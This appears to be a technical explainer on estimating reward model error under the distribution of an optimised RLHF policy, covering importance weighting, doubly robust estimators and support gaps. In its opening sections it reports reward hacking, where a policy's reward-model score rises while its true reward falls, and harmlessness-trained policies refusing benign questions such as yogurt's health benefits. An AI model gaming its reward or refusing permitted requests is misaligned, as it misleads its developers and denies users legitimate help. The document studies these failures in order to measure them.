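# Estimating reward model error on the states a deployed policy will visit

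## What is being estimated, and why does held-out accuracy not answer it?

A reward model is a learned function that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers build one when judging every output for the quality they want would be too slow or too expensive. They collect a limited number of judgements, fit the reward model to them, and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. That training changes what the system produces, so the reward model then scores outputs unlike those it learned from, and its accuracy on the old outputs may not carry over. Estimating its error on the new outputs without judging them all is a case of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating a quantity under one way of acting from data gathered under another.

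*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda, says that a reward model should ideally stay accurate on states the agent has never visited, and illustrates the difficulty with Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. During training, the agent's score under the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted.

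### Policies, labels and the training loop

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The language model is therefore the policy, written π(y | x), which is the probability of response y given prompt x.

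Their survey describes the standard training loop, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a pre-trained language model on examples of good responses, which yields a base policy. They then sample pairs of responses and ask annotators which is better. In one real pair from the survey, the prompt asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer. Developers fit the reward model, r̂(x, y), to these verdicts, called labels, so that preferred responses score higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses. Usually the algorithm also penalises the KL divergence from the base policy, which is the average log ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the base policy's, taken over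 the new policy's responses. Best-of-N is a simpler alternative that needs no further training. It draws N responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score.

The labels stand in for the true reward, r*(x, y), which the designers want maximised but nobody observes directly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) builds this into its set-up, in which annotators supply a fixed number of comparisons, developers calibrate a proxy on them, and the policy maximises the proxy within a KL budget. Automatic checkers reduce the difference between the labels and the true reward but don't eliminate it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) notes that rewards for mathematical reasoning usually ignore the intermediate steps, and that unit tests for code are inherently incomplete.

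Experiments need some r* to compare against, so researchers commonly treat a large "gold" reward model as the true reward and train a smaller one on its labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and much of the evidence on language models since then comes from the same design. It makes the smaller model's error measurable, but it assumes that the gold model has no errors that matter.

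### The reward error and the two distributions

The reward error at a given prompt and response is

e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y).

A positive value means that the reward model overrates the response. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses this definition and distinguishes two distributions. The labelled distribution, from which the training data is drawn, consists of prompts from a labelling pool and responses from the base policy or a mixture of earlier policies. The policy distribution consists of prompts from wherever the optimised policy is used and that policy's own responses. The two distributions can differ in their prompts, responses, or both.

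Suppose a developer wants to know how well a policy π performs. The reward model supplies a prediction, the mean of r̂ over π's outputs. The true performance is the mean of r* over the same outputs. Subtracting one from the other gives

E_π[r̂] − E_π[r*] = E_π[r̂ − r*] = E_π[e],

where E_π is the average over the policy distribution. The step uses only the fact that a difference of averages is the average of the differences, so it holds exactly, for any policy and any reward model. If the training objective includes a KL penalty, the same penalty appears in the predicted and the true objective and cancels, as Tang and colleagues note.

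The average is over π's own outputs, so each error is weighted by how often π gives that response. A large error contributes nothing if π never gives the response, and half its size if π gives it half the time.

### A running example

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reward model is exactly right about A and B but badly wrong about C, which the base policy produces once in a thousand draws.

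| Response | Base policy | Optimised policy | True reward r* | Model score r̂ | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.299 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Under the base policy, the predicted performance is 0.5107 and the true performance is 0.5098, so the reward model looks almost perfect. The optimised policy has moved half its probability onto C. Its predicted performance is 0.80 and its true performance is 0.35, a mean error of 0.45. The score has risen while the true reward has fallen, a pattern called reward hacking. The mean error grew because the new policy changed the weights on the reward model's errors, even though the reward model is the same function under both policies.

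Real reward models have their own versions of C. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained with heavy weight on harmlessness that refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a second reward model not used in training penalised them. This conflict did not arise on a dataset of genuinely harmful prompts, because refusal was the correct response to them. The error therefore depended on both the prompts and the policy's habit of refusing.

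### Mean error, squared error and ranking error

"How accurate is the reward model?" can mean at least three things, and a good answer to one may not hold for the others.

The mean error is E[e], the quantity derived above. A developer needs it to correct a forecast of performance. Overrating and underrating cancel out in the mean, so a reward model that scores half the outputs 0.5 too high and the rest 0.5 too low has a mean error of zero.

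Positive and negative errors cannot cancel in the mean squared error, E[e²]. Its square root, the root-mean-square error, is never smaller than the absolute value of the mean error under the same distribution. Theorists usually start from its value on the labelled distribution to bound the error on other distributions.

The pairwise ranking error is the probability that the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two independently drawn responses is better. Reward model benchmarks usually publish its complement, held-out accuracy, which is how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher on labelled pairs that were not used in training.

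| Target | Under the base policy | Under the optimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.0009 | 0.45 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.028 | 0.64 |
| Pairwise ranking error | 0.2% | 50% |

The ranking figures include pairs in which both draws give the same response, which no reward model can misrank. Among pairs of different responses, held-out accuracy in the example is 99.5% under the base policy but zero under the optimised policy, because every such pair there compares A with C.

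Even on a single distribution, a reward model can have a small squared error and a large ranking error, or the reverse. Sriraman and Block (2026) show this in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the ranking, so best-of-N still chooses the same response. Conversely, if two responses have true rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 and the reward model swaps their scores, the squared error is only one millionth, but the model ranks the pair wrongly every time. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small ranking error does not guarantee a small loss of expected true reward. They regard this as a reason to judge policies by win-rate, the share of comparisons a policy's responses win against a reference policy's. A developer who needs the mean error can also take it as a reason to be cautious about accuracy figures.

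Definitions of the problem also vary with the choice of target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference in preference-prediction quality between the training distribution and the optimised policy's distribution. This is a gap in ranking error, whereas Tang and colleagues bound the mean error. A reward model could have a small gap in one sense and a large gap in the other.

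### What comparisons leave undetermined

Most preference data consist of comparisons, and comparisons do not pin down r̂ completely. The usual statistical model, due to Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ depend on the difference in reward:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Adding any amount g(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the probability of every comparison unchanged, because g(x) enters both terms and cancels. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) proves this for rankings of any number of responses, and states that the original and shifted rewards also lead to the same optimal policy under a KL penalty, so the shift is harmless for training.

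The constant does matter for estimating the error. Adding 0.2 to every score in the running example raises the mean error to 0.2009 under the base policy and 0.65 under the optimised one, and this change can't be detected from any number of comparisons. The difference between the two policies stays at 0.4491. So with comparison labels alone, a sensible target is the change in mean error from one policy to another on the same prompts. Equivalently, an analyst can fix the constant by convention, for instance by setting the base policy's average reward on each prompt to zero for both r̂ and r*. If the two policies face different mixes of prompts, the constants no longer cancel and the result depends on the convention.

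Sriraman and Block go further and ask whether, when the only evidence is pairwise, there is a meaningful numerical r* at all, beyond the order it puts on responses. The Bradley–Terry model does supply a scale based on how often annotators disagree, so a response that wins 73% of the time is one unit better. But that scale is only as good as the model, and it fails where annotators are unanimous. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, the squared error is typically not observable from pairwise labels. Numerical labels, such as graded ratings or a verified pass or fail, avoid this problem, and the mean error is best justified where developers have them.

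### Held-out accuracy against trained policies

The running example is deliberately extreme. Several groups have trained policies against reward models of different accuracy to see whether held-out accuracy misleads in practice.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reward models' held-out accuracy with the quality of the policies they trained for creative writing. The reward models were language models that read two stories and picked the better one, and a 32-billion-parameter judge served as the true reward. Some reward models wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, while others gave the verdict directly. The reasoning judges had higher held-out accuracy at every size, but when policies were trained on their own fresh outputs, the direct judges produced the better peak policy in seven of eight matched settings. Among checkpoints of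 a single reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. In another comparison, a policy trained with a tuned reasoning judge reached a high peak but then declined so much that it finished behind a policy trained with the untuned version of the same judge, whose accuracy was about 60%.

These results depend on the 32-billion-parameter judge used as the stand-in. It was itself a direct judge from the same model family, so it may favour the policies of similar judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of outputs, the direct judges' policies won 42, close to an even split. The reversal is well supported for that particular r*, but whether it holds for writing quality remains open.

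Shang and colleagues trained four language models, each against 13 reward models, with another reward model as the ground truth, and correlated ranking accuracy with the gain in true reward. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for variants of accuracy that they had designed to predict the gain better. They measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training, so unfamiliar prompts cannot be the whole explanation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result on 12 simulated control tasks, where reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to policies that performed similarly.

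Distribution shift is only one cause of a weak correlation like this. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that some reward errors are harmless and a few help. For example, learning speeds up when the reward model underrates a mediocre response that the policy would otherwise settle on, but this error still lowers measured accuracy. The quality of the final policy is therefore an imperfect measure of the reward error, and these experiments provide more direct evidence against accuracy as a predictor of outcomes than about the size of E_π[e].

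*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative contrast because it includes a case where accuracy does predict performance. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. Under reinforcement learning, the relationship mostly disappeared. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, and some top scorers did badly when they were derived from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Best-of-16 can only return one of 16 samples from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so accuracy on ordinary outputs is plausibly a better predictor of performance under best-of-16.

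More labels of the same kind would not solve the problem either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers the usual case, in which the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly. With unlimited labels on the base policy's responses, the model converges to the best approximation for those responses, which generally differs from the best approximation for a later policy's responses.

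### Three situations

What an analyst can do about E_π[e] depends on when the question comes up.

*The policy does not exist yet.* A developer may be choosing between reward models or deciding how hard to optimise. They can easily sample from the base policy, score the samples and compute their log-probabilities under that policy, but they cannot sample from the future policy or compute its probabilities. They can only reason about a class of policies, such as all those within a given KL budget. Aouad and colleagues take this approach when they ask how large a budget a given number of comparisons can support. Best-of-N is a partial exception, because the developer can already produce the future system's outputs by drawing N responses from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest score.

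*The policy exists and labels are scarce.* This is the case after a training run and before release. The developer can draw any number of responses, score each one, and compute its probability under both the old and the new policy. Sriraman and Block assume in their model of computation that sampling and scoring take little compute, since current software does both quickly and in parallel. Ackermann and colleagues call human comparisons on the new responses "both costly and time-consuming", so they use the known probability ratios, called importance weights, to apply the old labels to the new policy. In the running example, 10,000 scored draws from the optimised policy would estimate its predicted performance of 0.80 to within about 0.004. All the remaining uncertainty is about the true performance, and more scores would not reduce it. An outside auditor often has samples but no log-probabilities.

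*The policy is already deployed.* Prompts now come from real users, so the logs are a sample from the actual policy distribution and nobody has to guess the mix of prompts. Scores are still easy to compute, as are log-probabilities for anyone with the model's weights. Trusted labels cost as much as before, and annotators may not be allowed to read private conversations. Complaints and ratings are free, but they come only from users who choose to send them, and a user who received a confident wrong answer may have no reason to complain.

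## How can labels from one policy be reused for another?

A label describes a response, so it applies no matter which policy produced that response. If a new policy writes a summary that annotators have already judged, nobody needs to judge it again. The policies differ only in how often they produce each response. A developer who knows these frequencies for both policies can correct for the difference, and most off-policy evaluation builds on this correction.

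### Reweighting the labelled errors

Suppose a developer has n responses from a labelling policy μ, usually the base policy, and a trusted numerical label for each. Subtracting each label from the reward model's score gives the errors e₁, …, eₙ. The developer wants the mean error under a different policy, π. For one prompt x,

E_π[e] = Σ_y π(y | x) e(x, y) = Σ_y μ(y | x) · [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)] · e(x, y) = E_μ[w e].

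The second step multiplies and divides each term by μ(y | x). The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, w(x, y). Averaging over prompts extends the identity to a whole dataset, as long as both policies face the same mix of prompts. If the mixes differ, the weight needs a second factor for the ratio of the prompts' probabilities. Replacing the average over μ with an average over the labelled sample gives the importance-weighted estimate, which statisticians also call inverse propensity scoring:

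(1/n) Σ wᵢ eᵢ.

A case with two responses shows the arithmetic.

| Response | Labelling policy μ | Target policy π | Weight w | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.286 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.333 | −0.10 |

Under the labelling policy, the two errors nearly cancel, so the mean error is 0.005. Reweighting that policy's draws gives 0.7 × 1.286 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.333 × 0.10 = 0.045 − 0.010 = 0.035. This equals the target policy's mean error, 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.10.

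The estimate requires correct weights, and μ must give some probability to everything that π can produce. Under those conditions it is unbiased, whatever pattern the errors follow. Its weakness is variance. If the labels have no noise, the variance is

(1/n) · (E_π[w e²] − E_π[e]²),

so the damage comes from responses with both a large weight and a large error. In the two-response case no weight exceeds 1.3, and 100 labels give a standard error of 0.0045. In the running example, response C has a weight of 0.50/0.001 = 500 and an error of 0.9. Even 1,000 labels then give a standard error of 0.45, as large as the mean error itself. Noisy labels add a further term, E_π[w σ²]/n, where σ² is the variance of a label.

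### Normalising and clipping the weights

The weights average exactly one over all possible draws from μ, but seldom over a particular sample. Suppose 100 labels happen to include 65 As and 35 Bs instead of 70 and 30. The weights then average 0.952, and the importance-weighted estimate is 0.0301. The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Σ wᵢ eᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Here the self-normalised estimate is 0.0316, somewhat closer to 0.035. It is a weighted average of the observed errors, so it can't fall outside their range, but the plain estimate can. If 1,000 labels in the running example include three Cs, the plain estimate is 1.35, although no response has an error above 0.9. The self-normalised estimate is about 0.68. Adding 0.2 to every score raises the self-normalised estimate by exactly 0.2, whereas the plain estimate rises by 0.2 times the average weight.

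The self-normalized estimator is somewhat biased, because its numerator and denominator are both random and the mean of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the means. The bias vanishes as labels accumulate. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) uses the estimator to derive a lower confidence bound on a policy's reward. The bound's bias and variance terms depend only on the weights, so an analyst can compute them by simulating fresh draws from the labelling policy. However, the theorem requires every context to have exactly one correct action, which rules out most open-ended writing.

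Clipping is a blunter way to reduce variance. The analyst picks a threshold M and replaces any larger weight with M:

(1/n) Σ min(wᵢ, M) eᵢ.

Clipping the weights at M prevents any single label from dominating, but it undercounts every response whose weight exceeds M. On average, this lowers the estimate by E_π[(1 − M/w) e], taken over those responses. With M = 10 in the running example, the clipped estimate averages 0.009, while the true mean error is 0.45. Clipping is safe when the heavily weighted responses have small errors, but in this example C has a large weight and the largest error.

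### Modelling the error

The direct method uses no weights. The developer fits a model ê(x, y) that predicts the reward model's error, draws m fresh responses from π, and averages the predictions:

(1/m) Σ ê(xⱼ, yⱼ).

This method suits language models because fresh responses are easy to generate and the developer doesn't need to know any probabilities. Some of its variance comes from the fresh draws, which enough sampling removes. The rest comes from fitting ê to a limited number of labels. The method's bias is E_π[ê − e], the average mistake of the error model on the target policy's responses.

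This bias is hard to rule out because the developer has fitted ê on one policy's responses and applied it to another's, and the reward model's own errors arose in the same way. The method helps when the errors follow a simpler pattern than quality does. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit a curve that converts a language model judge's scores into predicted expert labels. They include response length as an input because such judges often favour long answers. The difference between the raw and converted scores corresponds to ê. The curve they fitted on one policy's responses remained accurate on average for three other policies, but it overrated a policy they had instructed to be unhelpful.

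In the running example, every error in a labelled sample without any Cs is zero, so almost any fitting method would predict an error of zero for C too.

The labels used for ê, or for reweighting, should not be ones that the reward model trained on. A reward model fits its training labels more closely than new ones, so its errors on them underestimate its error on new ones. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the fitted model is independent of the evaluation data, and suggests splitting the dataset to achieve this.

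### Combining a model with weights

The doubly robust estimate starts from the direct estimate and uses the labelled data to correct it:

(1/m) Σ ê(xⱼ, yⱼ) + (1/n) Σ wᵢ (eᵢ − êᵢ).

The first sum is over fresh responses from π. The second is over labelled responses from μ and gives an importance-weighted estimate of the error model's error.

To see what happens when either component is wrong, suppose the developer computes the weights from an estimate μ̂ of the labelling policy, and let ϱ = μ/μ̂, which is 1 wherever the estimate is right. The second sum then averages E_π[ϱ (e − ê)]. Adding E_π[ê] and subtracting the true value E_π[e] leaves a bias of

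E_π[(1 − ϱ)(ê − e)].

This applies Dudík and colleagues' result to reward errors. The bias is an average of products, so it is zero if the weights are right (ϱ = 1) or if the error model is right (ê = e). By comparison, the direct method has a bias of E_π[ê − e], and plain reweighting has a bias of E_π[(ϱ − 1) e].

To illustrate with the two-response case, suppose the wrong weights are calculated as if the labelling policy produced A and B equally often, and the wrong error model predicts 0.03 for A instead of 0.05. The true value is 0.035, and the table gives each method's average estimate.

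| Weights | Error model | Reweighted | Direct | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.042 |

Both components are wrong here, and the doubly robust estimate still has the smallest bias, but this isn't guaranteed. If μ̂ is a third of the true probability everywhere, ϱ is 3, and the correction overshoots, leaving a bias twice as large as the error model's and in the opposite direction.

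A good error model also reduces variance, because the weights now multiply e − ê instead of e. The weights still multiply the label noise. Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine classification datasets, in which the logged policy picked a class at random and the data recorded only whether that pick was correct. The direct method had a large bias because its linear model fitted poorly. Reweighting and the doubly robust method were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. These conditions were favourable, because picking at random from at most 26 classes meant that no weight could exceed 26.

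The guarantee fails where overlap is missing. If μ never produces a response, that response never enters the second sum, and nothing corrects the error model there. In the bias formula, ϱ is then 0, so the error model's mistake counts in full. No choice of weights can help, because a correct weight would require dividing by zero.

When overlap is thin, the doubly robust estimate is still correct on average over many datasets, but that guarantee is nearly useless to a developer who has only one. In the running example, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 labels include no C. If ê is zero, every weighted residual is then zero, so the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero. With one C the estimate is 0.45, and with two it is 0.90.

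Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, propose a compromise called SWITCH. It reweights the labels for responses with weights below a threshold and uses the fitted model for the rest, so only the model's mistakes on heavily weighted responses cause bias. They choose the threshold that minimises the estimated variance plus the square of the largest possible bias. On ten classification datasets, a version that uses the doubly robust estimate below the threshold outperformed all the standard estimators. But this procedure would also go wrong on a sample without any Cs, because the estimated variance of plain reweighting would be zero and the procedure would not switch to the model.

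Wang and colleagues prove that when contexts rarely repeat and no reliable model of rewards is available, no method can improve on reweighting or the doubly robust estimate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Prompts to a language model seldom repeat exactly, so this limit probably applies to them.

Most of this literature estimates a policy's true reward, whereas here the quantity of interest is a reward model's error. The two tasks are closely linked. If the reward model r̂ serves as the fitted model, the doubly robust estimate of true reward is

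E_π[r̂] − (1/n) Σ wᵢ eᵢ.

A developer who subtracts a reweighted error from the predicted performance is therefore already using a doubly robust estimate of the true performance.

### The weight of a whole response

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The log of the weight is therefore a sum:

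log w(x, y) = Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log μ(y_t | x, y_<t)].

To compute it, a developer feeds the recorded response through both models and reads off the probability each assigns to every token in it. This procedure, called teacher forcing, takes one pass through each model and no new sampling.

Small differences between the two policies' token probabilities compound over a long response. If π gives each of 200 tokens a probability 2% higher than μ does, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If each probability is 2% lower, the weight is about 0.018. Numerical errors compound too, so a consistent error of 0.01 in each log-probability changes the weight of a 200-token response by a factor of about seven. Landesberg and Narayan checked their weights on a clone of the labelling policy, for which every weight should be one. The computed weights were so uneven that the effective sample size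 was only 26% of the nominal size. They note that the reliability of teacher forcing depends on how a provider implements its API.

The denominator must also reflect the sampling settings the developer used to generate the labelled responses. Changing the temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common) or excluding unlikely tokens changes the probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the weights always exist in principle, because a language model's output layer gives every possible response a non-zero probability. This is no longer guaranteed if the developer excluded unlikely tokens, because some responses then have zero probability.

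### When the labelling policy is unknown

Public preference datasets often contain responses from one or more models built by other developers. If the models and their shares are known, the denominator is the average of their probabilities, weighted by share. Otherwise the developer has to estimate μ. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) does this by fine-tuning a language model on the logged responses and using its probabilities in place of the true ones.

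Estimating the policy that produced the sample can work better than using its true probabilities. In the sample with 65 As and 35 Bs, the true probabilities gave an estimate of 0.0301. The observed frequencies, 0.65 and 0.35, give weights of 1.385 and 0.286, and the estimate is then exactly 0.035. Using the frequencies corrects for A having come up less often than expected. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2019) found that estimating the policy from the same data often lowered the mean squared error in simulated control tasks. It also proves that the resulting estimate is biased in finite samples but converges to the right value if the class of policies being fitted includes the true one.

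They also found that letting the estimated policy depend on earlier states and actions could reduce the error further in large samples, even though the true policy ignored that history. In *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain that a longer history steadily reduces the large-sample variance but increases the bias in small samples. They extend this result to doubly robust estimators.

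For language models, overfitting limits the benefit. If each prompt appears once in the data, a sufficiently flexible model can give the recorded response a probability of one. The weight then becomes π(y | x) alone, which is tiny for any long response and doesn't measure how the two policies differ. Hanna and colleagues suggest using separate validation data to limit overfitting. Xu and colleagues estimate μ on separate data or by splitting the sample, which loses the correction for chance variation in the sample but keeps the doubly robust theory valid.

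### When the labels are comparisons

What a developer can estimate from comparisons depends on which policy the two responses are supposed to come from.

Suppose the developer wants the pairwise ranking error on the target policy's own outputs, so both responses should come from π. Two independent draws produce the pair y, y′ with probability π(y | x) π(y′ | x), whereas the labelling policy produced it with probability μ(y | x) μ(y′ | x). The annotator's verdict depends only on the two responses, so its probability cancels. Ackermann and colleagues obtain the weight of the pair as the product of the two response weights:

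w(x, y, y′) = w(x, y) · w(x, y′).

In the two-response case, suppose the reward model ranks A and B the wrong way round. Mixed pairs make up 42% of the labelling policy's pairs, and each has a weight of 1.286 × 0.333 = 0.429. The reweighted ranking error is therefore 0.42 × 0.429 = 18%, which is how often the target policy produces a mixed pair.

Taking the product makes large weights much larger. In the running example, a pair of Cs has a weight of 250,000. The mean squared weight, which largely determines the variance, rises from about 250 for single responses to about 63,000 for pairs. Ackermann and colleagues use pair weights to retrain a reward model. In their language-model experiments, they control the variance by raising the weights to the power 0.001, which turns even 250,000 into about 1.01. Weights this close to equal are suitable only for slight adjustments to the training, because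 a weighted average that uses them is close to an unweighted average over the old data.

A single weight is enough if only one of the two responses has to come from π. Xu and colleagues estimate how often annotators would prefer the target policy's response to one from the labelling policy. The second response in each logged pair is already a draw from the labelling policy, so only the first needs reweighting. By symmetry, the developer can also swap the two roles and use each label twice. If Z is 1 when the annotator prefers y and 0 otherwise, the estimated win-rate is the average of

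½ [w(x, y) Z + w(x, y′)(1 − Z)].

This also provides a measure of reward model error that comparisons can identify. Let ĝ be the probability that y wins, computed from the reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. Applying the same weights to the prediction's error gives the amount by which the reward model overstates the target policy's win-rate:

(1/2n) Σ [wᵢ − wᵢ′] (ĝᵢ − Zᵢ).

In the two-response case, suppose the reward model predicts that A beats B 80% of the time, but annotators prefer A 70% of the time. Counting two identical responses as a draw, the predicted win-rate is 0.56 and the true one is 0.54. The formula recovers the difference of 0.02. Offsets that depend only on the prompt cancel inside ĝ, so the missing constant does not affect the estimate.

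To estimate the change in mean error between two policies, the developer has to fit a model of the true reward to many comparisons and use it as in the direct method. A single yes-or-no verdict is an unbiased observation of the probability that one response wins, but the difference in reward is a nonlinear function of that probability, so no function of one verdict estimates it without bias. The resulting estimate depends on both the fitted model and the Bradley–Terry assumption.

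Xu and colleagues add their reweighted correction to a direct estimate of the win-rate, which makes the combination doubly robust. They tested it on generated film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences. The target policy's true win-rate against the policy that generated the data was 0.681. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the weights by using a language model without the fine-tuning. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and barely fell beyond 800 comparisons. When only one was wrong, the error fell substantially as the data grew, and when both were right it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons. The result agrees with the theory, which assumes that the weights are bounded, but it is weak evidence about a target policy that has moved far from the data.

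For logs that contain rankings of several responses, *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy's value as the probability that the response it ranks first is also the annotator's favourite. To reuse the logged rankings, the paper weights each set of responses by the ratio of its probabilities under the new policy and the logging policy, where a set's probability is the sum over all its possible orders. Order can be ignored because, in the paper's model of preferences, the annotator's ranking depends on which responses are in the list and not on the order in which the policy presented them. The resulting estimate has lower variance than one that weights each list by the probability of its exact order, and if the list contains every possible response, all the weights equal one.

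In simulations with seven possible responses, the doubly robust version of the set method was the most accurate when the preference model was correct. When the researchers added enough error to the preference model, the direct method became less accurate than the reweighted ones, while the doubly robust estimates lost less accuracy. They then used 500 real prompts with seven responses each, treated the language model Phi3 as the labelling policy, and gradually moved the target policy towards Llama3. For lists of more than two responses, set weighting was the most accurate method, and weighting by exact lists was the worst at every length. For pairs, the direct method did well because the best two responses were usually about equally good, so a constant prediction of 0.5 was nearly right. All these tests restrict each policy to seven candidate responses, which makes overlap far better than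 if the policies could write anything.

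## What can be known where the labelled data has no support?

Reweighting depends on a condition about support, the set of outputs to which a distribution gives non-zero probability. The support of the labelling policy μ must include everything that the target policy π produces:

μ(y | x) > 0 whenever π(y | x) > 0.

The labelling policy must be able to produce every response that π can give, but it may also produce responses that π never gives, such as B in the running example. Those responses get a weight of zero, so their labels go unused. The same condition applies to prompts. If users ask about tax law and the labelling pool contains no tax law prompts, no response to those questions has support.

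### How estimators fill the gap

Let U be the set of responses that π gives but μ never does. No labelled response belongs to U, so the reweighted estimate averages

E_μ[w e] = E_π[e] − E_π[e · 1_U],

where 1_U is 1 for a response in U and 0 for any other. Its bias is minus the contribution of the unsupported responses to the mean error. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove this for a policy's reward, and the same steps apply to the reward error. More labels reduce the variance but leave this bias unchanged.

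Suppose the base policy in the running example could never produce C and gave C's probability of 0.001 to B. The reward model makes no errors on A or B, so the reweighted estimate is always zero, while the true mean error is still 0.45. In effect, plain reweighting sets the error on every unsupported response to zero, the self-normalised estimate sets the mean error on unsupported responses to the mean on supported ones, and the doubly robust estimate uses the error model's predictions for unsupported responses. If the error on A were 0.1 and the error model predicted 0.2 for C, the three estimates would average 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, while the true mean error would be 0.50.

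Sachdeva and colleagues show the effect of such a hidden assumption by shifting every reward from a 0-to-1 scale to a scale from −1 to 0. The shift doesn't change which policy is best, but it badly damaged the policies they trained with plain reweighting, because the assumed reward of zero went from being the worst possible value to the best.

The weights also provide a check that needs no rewards, because they average one when support is complete and otherwise average one minus the share of π's responses that lack support. In the modified example, A has a weight of 0.714 and B has a weight of zero, so the average is 0.5 and half of π's responses are unsupported. However, the check can't distinguish an impossible response from a rare one. If the base policy produces C once in a thousand draws, a sample of 1,000 labels that happens to contain no C also gives an average weight of about 0.5.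 A developer with access to both language models can check support more directly by drawing fresh responses from π, computing each one's probability under the labelling policy's actual sampling settings, and counting the zeros.

### The range left open

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) separates the part of the target quantity that the data determine from the rest. It estimates the first part by reweighting and uses assumptions to bound the second. Even unlimited data would narrow the answer only to a range, which is called partial identification. The weakest assumption in the paper is that outcomes lie between known limits, which gives Manski bounds.

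For reward error, the developer already knows the score of every response, and only the true reward is missing. Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and 1. If a share u of π's responses lacks support and their mean score is s, they contribute between

u(s − 1) and u s

to the mean error. In the modified running example, u is 0.5 and s is 1.0, and A adds no error. The mean error could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the true performance anything from 0.30 to 0.80. The labelled data fit every value in that range equally well.

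The width of the range is always u, but its position depends on the scores. With a mean score of 0.5, the contribution in this example would lie between −0.25 and 0.25, so the reward model might be overrating or underrating the unsupported responses. With a mean score of 0.95, it would lie between −0.025 and 0.475. A policy optimised for high scores moves towards responses that the reward model rates near the top of the scale, which it can overrate by much more than it can underrate. Plain reweighting assumes a contribution of zero, which is then close to the most favourable value in the range.

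These limits require the true reward to have a known minimum and maximum in the same units as the score, as graded ratings and pass-or-fail checks do. A reward model trained on comparisons has an unbounded scale, so the range for its mean error is infinite. The amount by which a win-rate is overstated still has finite limits, because a win-rate must lie between 0 and 1.

### Support on paper and in practice

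In theory, every response has support unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, because the softmax that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each position, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the developer collected the labelled responses with one of these methods, and the target policy picks an excluded token once in every 200 tokens on average. If these picks are independent, a 200-token response avoids all excluded tokens with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the other 63% of responses have no support.

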